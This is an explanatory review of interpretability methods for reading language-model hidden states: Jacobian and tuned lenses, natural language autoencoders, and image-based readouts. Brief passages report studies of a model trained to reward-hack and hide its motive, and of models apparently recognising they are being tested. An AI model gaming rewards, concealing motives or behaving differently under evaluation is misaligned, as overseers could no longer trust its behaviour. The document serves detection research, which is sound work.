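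Matching the final prediction helps show how early that prediction becomes available, but it is less useful for finding the steps in between. If a question asks for a planet's colour and a middle layer has identified the planet as Mars, a tuned lens can learn that such states usually lead to "red" and show "red" before the model has computed it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens from the model's response to small changes. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of a final-layer state would change if one coordinate of h rose slightly. If h is the state at layer ℓ and position t, the lens uses

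M = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Later positions matter because a state can contain information that the model will put into words only after several more tokens.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the particular context and keeps those that are similar in almost every context. Suppose that a small push in some direction raises the score for "red" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so this direction does not change the lens's score for "red". In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) similarly conclude that the lens in general favours what they call coherent features, roughly those along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. A concept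 whose effect varies with context could therefore be present in a hidden state but missing from the list of words.

A derivative can work better than a direct fit between earlier and later states. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the two and traces their differences to non-linear effects and to data that do not follow a bell curve. For example, suppose that a state is a single number and its final value is the cube of its earlier value. If the earlier values follow a standard bell curve, the average derivative and the slope of the best straight line are both 3. If the earlier value is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope of the best line is 1. The line describes where states usually end up, while the derivative describes what would happen if we changed them. The tuned lens also learns where states usually lead, although it isn't exactly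 a straight-line fit.

### Reading a grid of layers and positions

The usual display is a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. Each cell shows the word the lens ranks first. Reading up a column shows how the top word at one position changes from layer to layer, and reading along a row compares positions at the same layer. Some viewing tools also let the user pick a word and colour every cell by that word's rank, which can reveal a word that never ranks first.

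Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 silently. They then read the column for "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly":

| Depth | Words in the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|
| Final layers | edly |
| Later middle layers | seven |
| Middle layers | nine |
| Earlier middle layers | arithmetic, math |

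From the bottom up, the column shows words for the kind of task, then the intermediate result (3² = 9), then the answer. Only the last few layers show the next token of the sentence the model is copying. The number words appear in neither the instruction nor the output, so the lens is not just repeating nearby text. Across many such trials, the target almost never appeared without an instruction to think about it, although an instruction to ignore it also made it appear some of the time.

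A longer sum is a stricter test because its steps must happen in a fixed order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens on Claude Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers number depth from 0 to 100, and 42 reached the top of the list about eight points after 21 on this scale.

*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article with its own tests, compares lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26, alongside "legs", and "eight" followed at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

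### Which lens shows the steps in between?

Examples like these are easy to pick by hand, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with unspoken intermediate concepts they knew in advance. They counted how often each lens ranked the concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though only slightly better than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens did worst, and almost never found the concept on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

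The researchers rank the tuned lens below the simpler logit lens because it tends to "skip ahead" to the output. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage as a predictor came almost entirely from the constant b. Without b, its lists were nearly the same as those of the logit lens. Because b is the same for every text, a reader might mistake a list of generally likely words for an early prediction.

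The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best of the three and the Jacobian lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens in most layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as desirable, since they designed the Jacobian lens to expose intermediate steps. That is reasonable, but it means that a lens can be better only for a stated purpose. The tuned lens is still the natural choice for studying when a prediction forms.

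*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also found a modest advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens on an unrelated model, Minerva 7B. The study counted an answer as readable if it was among the lens's top ten words. For four prompts, the answer was readable with the Jacobian lens but not with the logit lens. In those cases, the correct word ranked eighth or ninth with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens, so a more generous cut-off would have removed the difference.

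### Swapping one word for another

A word in the list may be a by-product that the model never uses. To check this, researchers can change the corresponding part of the hidden state and see whether the output changes accordingly. The Jacobian lens makes this easy because it gives every vocabulary word its own direction, the matching row of W_U M, so each direction is already labelled with a word.

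The swap measures how much of two such directions a state contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In the toy matrix, the row for "loan" contains 2 of the money direction and 0 of the water direction. Exchanging these amounts turns (4, 2, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 2, 6), which is the row for "lake".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, and it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, they chose targets that were not among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap. The swap moved the target into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

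This is partly true by construction, since the lens picks out directions that affect future words. So the researchers also built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the hidden state after "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the closest match they could build by adding 16 of the lens's directions with positive weights, and the remainder. The J-space is their name for the set of all states that such short sums can produce. The sums must be short because there are more words than coordinates, and sums of unlimited length could reach almost any state.

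| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | – | 88% |
| The part in the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, which suggests that the remainder had worked by changing the J-space in later layers. The J-space part makes up only 6 per cent of a natural concept vector, so the researchers had to amplify it about four times as much as the remainder to make all the changes the same size. The result therefore shows that the direction of a change strongly affects what the model reports, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its normal strength.

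Swapping intermediate steps is more persuasive because the model never outputs the swapped word. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which fits a model that identifies the animal first and then retrieves its number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

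The swap was less reliable when the same concept was used to answer different kinds of questions. The researchers swapped France and China, for example, in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and ran similar tests with months, animals and number words. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

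### Words the model does not use, and information without words

In one experiment, "Spanish" was clearly readable in the list but affected only some of the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that never named its language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered García Márquez, but when "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the hidden state, it answered Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish with or without the replacement. "Spanish" appeared in the lens's list about equally often in both tasks, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

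The lens can also fail to show information that a model seems to use, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a line-breaking task like the one that revealed Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts, no numbers appeared in the lens, although the model broke its lines at about the right place. Numbers appeared only when they asked for the count or for something that depended on it.

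The researchers describe several other limits. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. The list also leaves out relations, so it might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs to which. Some lists make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it.

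Later work suggests that the lens is at least partly responsible. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant called the R-lens, which changes the rules for computing the derivatives but leaves the model's own calculation unchanged. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the R-lens produced fewer irrelevant words and revealed some intermediate concepts in earlier layers than the original lens did.

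The ranked list and the J-space can also differ. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.24 between a concept's position in the list and its weight in the sum that defines the J-space. That weight was exactly zero in 90.9 per cent of the states. A concept can therefore rank high in the list but be absent from the J-space description of the same state, for instance because a similar word already accounts for that part of the state. The swap results for the J-space may not apply to every word near the top of the list.

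### Tests by other researchers

A replication on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the word the model finally predicted on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did better at 0 of 11 layers in the small model and at 1 of 23 in the medium model, where the difference was a single rank. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 did not change the result.

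Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly, but they had already reported that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, even on Claude. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little to correct. But the Jacobian lens also did worse when the replication tested words up to five positions ahead, although it averages over later positions and so might be expected to do well there. In the medium model, it fell further behind at greater distances.

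The replication shows that the Jacobian lens is not a general improvement on the logit lens, at least for small models. It does not contradict the main finding, because it did not test whether the lens reveals intermediate steps that the model does not output.

In the replication, leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the Jacobian lens's ranks in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, probably because the first token often has extremely large activations. The logit lens still did far better. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in M seemed to make the Jacobian lens outperform the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top words were then all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different ones appeared across the 60 prompts. Common words are often correct by chance, so a lens can score well on such a test without revealing anything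 about the state.

Results on larger models have been more favourable. Anthropic released code for the method and invited outside experts to comment on the work. One of them, an interpretability researcher, reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The researcher thinks there is strong evidence that models store intermediate results in readable directions, but recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It will miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

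The reviewer's team also found that Chinese phrases for "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. Each phrase is a single token in Qwen's vocabulary, but expressing it in English would take several. So what a lens can show depends partly on how the model's designers divided text into tokens.

Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models. It notes that swaps easily overshoot on smaller models, so users need to apply them to fewer layers. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that shows both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in every cell of the grid and lets the user edit a cell to test a reading.

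Other researchers have started to use the Jacobian lens as a measuring tool. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how often words related to falsehood appear in the lens while a model repeats a false statement. These words appeared often in the original model. After the model was trained to accept statements in a marked part of the prompt, they appeared no more often for false statements than for true ones. This result fits the idea that the trained model treats the statements as true, but the line-breaking result is a reason not to regard it as proof.

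The choice of words can determine whether such a measurement finds a signal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a certain marker. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a readout taken from Anthropic's work, the median AUC over four sets of prompts was 0.531, barely above chance. With a longer list of words, the median was 0.717, though the AUC on one of the four sets was still near chance.

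### A lens at every point in a large model

The lenses above usually read the residual stream once per layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, wanted to compare more places in larger models, including the inputs and outputs of attention and of the MLPs. Their method, OmniLens, trains lenses with the same goal as the tuned lens but makes M much smaller to store. For a state with d coordinates, it uses

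M = I + (α/r) B A,

where I is the identity, α is a fixed scale, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The product B A can change a state in at most r independent directions. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, a lens has about 530,000 trainable numbers, including its constant, compared with 16.8 million for a full matrix. Six small lenses together need only about 19 per cent as many numbers as one full lens.

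The saving reduces accuracy, and early layers are again the hardest to read. On GPT-2 small, the lenses with r = 64 gave the same top word as full ones 88.8 per cent of the time at the last layer, but only 70.3 per cent on average over all layers and 56.7 per cent at the first.

Training also takes a lot of memory, because the KL divergence covers the entire vocabulary for every token. OmniLens can compare only the model's most likely words, which saves memory but changes the goal of training. It can also add a random sample of the other words, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses, six per layer plus two more, for Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

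In one application, the lenses helped choose the layer at which to intervene. Some questions require a model to recall an unstated fact before it can answer, and adding a vector for that fact to the residual stream makes the right answer more likely. Adding the vector at the layer the lenses selected gave 61 per cent of the largest possible gain in a model with 8 billion parameters and 82 per cent in one with 70 billion. Adding it at the last layer gave 34 and 66 per cent.

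For toxic language, the lenses were a poor guide to where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues measured how often toxic words appeared in the lenses at six types of location, then subtracted a toxicity direction at each type and measured the change in the model's output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, subtracting the direction from the MLP outputs reduced toxicity the most, even though the fewest toxic words appeared there. Subtracting it from the MLP inputs, where many toxic words appeared, made the output more toxic. The researchers conclude that an intervention does not necessarily work best where a behaviour is most visible.

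The rank correlation between visibility and effect was −0.43, but with only six types of location, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't establish that visible locations are generally bad targets. The two MLP cases do show that someone who wants to change a behaviour has to test each location directly rather than rely on the words a lens displays there.

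## Can another model describe a hidden state in sentences or images?

Lenses produce lists of words without showing how the words are connected. A sentence can show those connections, so several methods insert a hidden state into a language model and let it generate a description. The main difficulty is that the model can write a fluent description even when the hidden state does not support it.

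### Inserting a hidden state into a new prompt

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. A researcher records the hidden state at one layer and position while a language model processes a text. The model then processes a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about x". At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the state for "x" with the recorded one, and the model continues the text. The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases that insert the state at the last layer, where only the unembedding remains.

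This method can describe hidden states from early layers, where the lenses mostly fail. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The output described a country in the United Kingdom for layers 1 and 2, a royal title for layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself for layer 6. The model seems to combine the last word with the earlier ones over these layers.

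Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. They prompt the model to summarise a message and insert the state into the prompt. Because the model often keeps writing after it has described the state, they give each word a relevancy score, which is its probability with the state inserted minus its probability without it. In the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" might have a probability of 0.6 with the state and 0.01 without it, giving a score of 0.59. "Attraction" might have a probability of 0.7 either way, because it follows naturally from "tourist", so its score would be 0.

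Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on descriptions of situations in a text-based game, asking which of two conditions an object was in. SelfIE was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. This is a modest result, since guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared their method with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact in the model GPT-J. Their method was clearly better on six and clearly worse on one. For example, it correctly identified a country's currency 51 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the probe. However, the comparison favoured their method, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared after insertion at any layer, while the probe was allowed only one attempt. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

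Even a correct answer doesn't show that the hidden state contained the currency, because the model could supply "yen" from its own weights if the state contained only "Japan". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information. The method only guarantees that any information from the original text reaches the description through the hidden state.

### Training a model to answer questions

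Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about hidden states. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, each training example consists of a hidden state, a question about it and the correct answer. The researchers know the answer because they control the text that produces the hidden state. In one example, a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes.

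Early models of this kind handled narrow tasks, such as interpreting SAE features or describing what a model had inferred about its user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains general-purpose models, called activation oracles, on a wider variety of tasks and tests them on tasks very different from those in training.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent. The oracles also confidently invented answers. When the topic was bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had learned from a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

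Any question-answering method has two further limits. The question provides a cue, so an oracle asked whether a model treats its user as Russian could make a plausible guess without using the hidden state. Researchers can also train only on cases where they already know the answer, which excludes most of what they want to discover.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE but uses a short English text instead of feature weights. A language model called the verbaliser turns a hidden state into a description. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and turns it back into a hidden state.

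The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the hidden state. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the hidden state came from. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and constant convert its state at the last token into the reconstruction.

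If h is the original state, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces

the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads to the reconstruction (0.8, 0.6) and another to (1, 0), the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.8, so the description that led to (0.8, 0.6) is much better by this measure. The researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean).

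The share would be 0.7 if the average error were 0.24 and the average distance were 0.8. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0.

Training has two stages, the first of which is supervised. At the start, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer state in place of a word's embedding. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the hidden state at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the hidden state from the summary. After this stage, NLAs typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance.

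The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same state, and training rewards those with a smaller reconstruction error, making them more likely. Ordinary gradient descent can't train the verbaliser through the reconstructor, because the words between them cannot change by small amounts. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions improved.

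This stage raised the share of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the share from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every hidden state, so researchers can apply it only to selected parts of a long text.

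### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the hidden state at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit. This suggests that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two hidden states, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get the direction of the edit, Δ. They then changed the model's real state at the line break to

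h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

The number α sets the length of the change relative to h, so at α = 0.5 the change is half as long as h. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

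Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the weaker result on Opus.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely without altering a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt had a formula rewarding even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to replace rewards with penalties and applied the resulting change at one token of the system prompt. Odd answers became much more common, although the edit did not name a number.

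Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, propose a weaker interpretation, in which the change carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had included a statement that even numbers are penalised. In that case, the state influences the choice, but it could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the original behaviour is hard to reproduce with the public version of the model.

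### Tracing a fault to the training data

The language-switching case is more convincing because its conclusion could be checked without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

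Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared early and persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

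Researchers tested more systematically whether NLAs help to investigate a model, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded its answers and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. With other interpretability tools, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

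### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective compares vectors and does not check whether a description is true. If a verbaliser described every state about money as "a text about cats" and every state about water as "a text about dogs", the reconstructor could learn this code and recover the states as well as it could from correct descriptions. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a description can contain enough information to identify a state without explaining what the state does.

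The verbaliser and reconstructor do not seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts or translated them into French, the reconstructions were only slightly worse. But this test doesn't rule out the code in the example, because "a text about cats" would work equally well in French.

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, and its results show the same gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

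The objective can also fail to reward a true description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to zero, so any reconstruction of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

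### How much do the descriptions invent?

The description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Invented details like this are common. Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split the NLAs' descriptions into separate claims and compare each claim with the text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

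The same descriptions were still informative, since a language model that saw only the description chose the true continuation of the text from ten options 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A claim that the text does not support can also be right about the model. For example, the planned rhyme "rabbit" was not in the text, so the test for unsupported claims would probably count it as unsupported. The percentages from that test therefore measure how far a reader can trust the descriptions as an account of the text, and give less information about whether claims about the model are accurate.

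The NLA for Opus 4.6 did better, especially on broad claims. About 64 per cent of its claims about themes were right, compared with 28 per cent about named entities and 24 per cent about specific details. Its false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For instance, a description for a passage on Korean historical records named a source the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues derive several rules for reading the descriptions:

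- Trust themes more than specific details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several token positions.
- Check claims about the text against the text itself.
- Confirm claims about the model with another method.

The evidence for the first two rules comes only from claims about the text. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, where readers most need a rule. Recurrence is also weaker evidence than independent agreement, because the same verbaliser writes all the descriptions and could repeat a mistake.

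The problem arises with descriptions that imply a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that these appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. They also tended to become rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same pattern would appear if the hidden state merely registered that a prompt sounded artificial. The measurements show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

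Researchers also disagree about whether training leads to more invented claims. In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three smaller open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the reconstructions improved. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. In the four-state example, "horizontal" would now earn a reward because it helps the reconstructor choose between a horizontal and a vertical state that both resemble the noisy copy. For Gemma 3 12B, 61 per cent of claims were unsupported or contradicted with Flow-NLA, compared with 78 per cent with the usual method, and the descriptions were about equally informative.

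### What happens if the warm start is false?

The summaries in the warm start are guesses by another model, so they could determine what the finished NLA writes. Independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing only the summaries. In the mildest test, they added to every summary a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it from all descriptions within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, 9 per cent of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps and 0.6 per cent after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor leave less room for others.

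The researchers then asked Claude to write false summaries. They trained one NLA on these and another on ordinary summaries, and had Claude judge the descriptions of 1,000 new texts:

| Summaries in the warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

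The two NLAs reconstructed the hidden states almost equally well, even though more than 99 per cent of one NLA's claims were implausible. This is direct evidence that the share of variance explained does not measure whether an NLA's claims are true. Reinforcement learning corrected the false warm start only slightly, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible.

The false summaries may have worked because they were partly true. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this part of a description seems to matter most. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, as in the example with cats and dogs.

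In a quick follow-up, the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarising it. This NLA also explained 0.67 of the variance, but it invented passages, often on the right subject and ending with the right word. All of these tests used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. But the objective is the same, and a larger model has at least as much freedom to satisfy it with false descriptions.

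### Drawing a hidden state

*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) turns hidden states into pictures. Its method, V-LENS, works on unified models, which process and generate both text and images. V-LENS takes the hidden state of a word and inserts it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own image generator then draws the result. Unlike feature visualisation, V-LENS needs no optimisation.

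States from different layers have different averages and spreads, so V-LENS adjusts them before inserting them. If x is the state minus the average state of its own layer, the inserted state is

v = μ + s × Dx/‖Dx‖.

Here, μ is the average state at the new layer, where the state goes in, and s is the typical distance of states from μ. D multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of its spread at the new layer to its spread at the old one. For example, suppose x is (2, 3), and the first coordinate varies twice as much at the new layer while the second varies equally at both layers. Then Dx is (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. If s is 10, V-LENS adds (8, 6) to μ.

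The researchers asked several models which continent the biggest land animal lives on. The models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but V-LENS produced an image of an elephant from the hidden state for "animal". Across five models and up to 16 such questions, V-LENS showed the unnamed object at least two-thirds of the time. The text lenses ranked the object among their top ten words for at most four questions per model.

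That success rate may be an overestimate. On a different set of 30 to 39 questions per model, V-LENS showed the unnamed object in an average of only 33 per cent of cases across three models. When the researchers drew the word without its hidden state, the rate fell to 3 per cent, so the pictures do depend on the context.

Context had a clearer effect on words with two meanings. Each test sentence used a word in both senses, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal, and both pictures had to be right. Four models succeeded for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, averaged over the two orders of the meanings, where chance would give about 6 to 8. V-LENS did much worse when the word did not name the object. In one pair of questions, for example, one described an elephant and the other a tree, and both descriptions ended with "trunk". Both pictures were right for only 2 to 8 of 30 such pairs, and only two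 of the four models did clearly better than chance.

If V-LENS fails to draw something, that is only weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information. After "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it", the picture for "it" should show the sandwich. If the second sentence is "He lit it", the picture should show the candle. Three of the four models often answered questions about such sentences correctly in words. But in two of those three, V-LENS did not draw the correct object for both versions in any of the 20 pairs, and in the third it did so for only four pairs. A picture also has to include details such as a pose and a background, which the image generator may add itself.

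Braun and colleagues then trained the text layers of these three models so that the picture for "it" would show the right object. The success rate on new texts rose from 2–11 per cent to 86–94 per cent. In a related experiment, they trained models on pictures of how an object changes, such as bread turning brown in a toaster, and then asked about the object in words. In Show-o2, correct answers on the training stories rose from 36 to 50 per cent, and pictures of the wrong outcome did not help. In HunyuanImage-3.0, they rose from 40 to 51 per cent with the right pictures and to 48 per cent with the wrong ones, so most of that gain did not depend on what the pictures showed. This training also changes the hidden states, so the clearer pictures it produces are not evidence about the original model.

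## How do these methods relate to explainable AI?

With lenses, written descriptions and pictures, researchers start from a hidden state and try to show what it contains. In explainable AI, they usually start from an output, such as a diagnosis or a refused loan, and look for the parts of the input that led to it. They usually give every pixel, word or other input feature an attribution score. For images, they display the scores as a heat map over the original image.

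Computing these scores doesn't require examining hidden states. But the same formulas also work on hidden states, and several methods combine the formulas with the directions and factors described above.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest method multiplies each feature by its gradient. If f(x) is the model's output for the input x, the score of feature i is

φ_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i.

For f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the input (2, 1), the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the output, 4.

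In a neural network, this method fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

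φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

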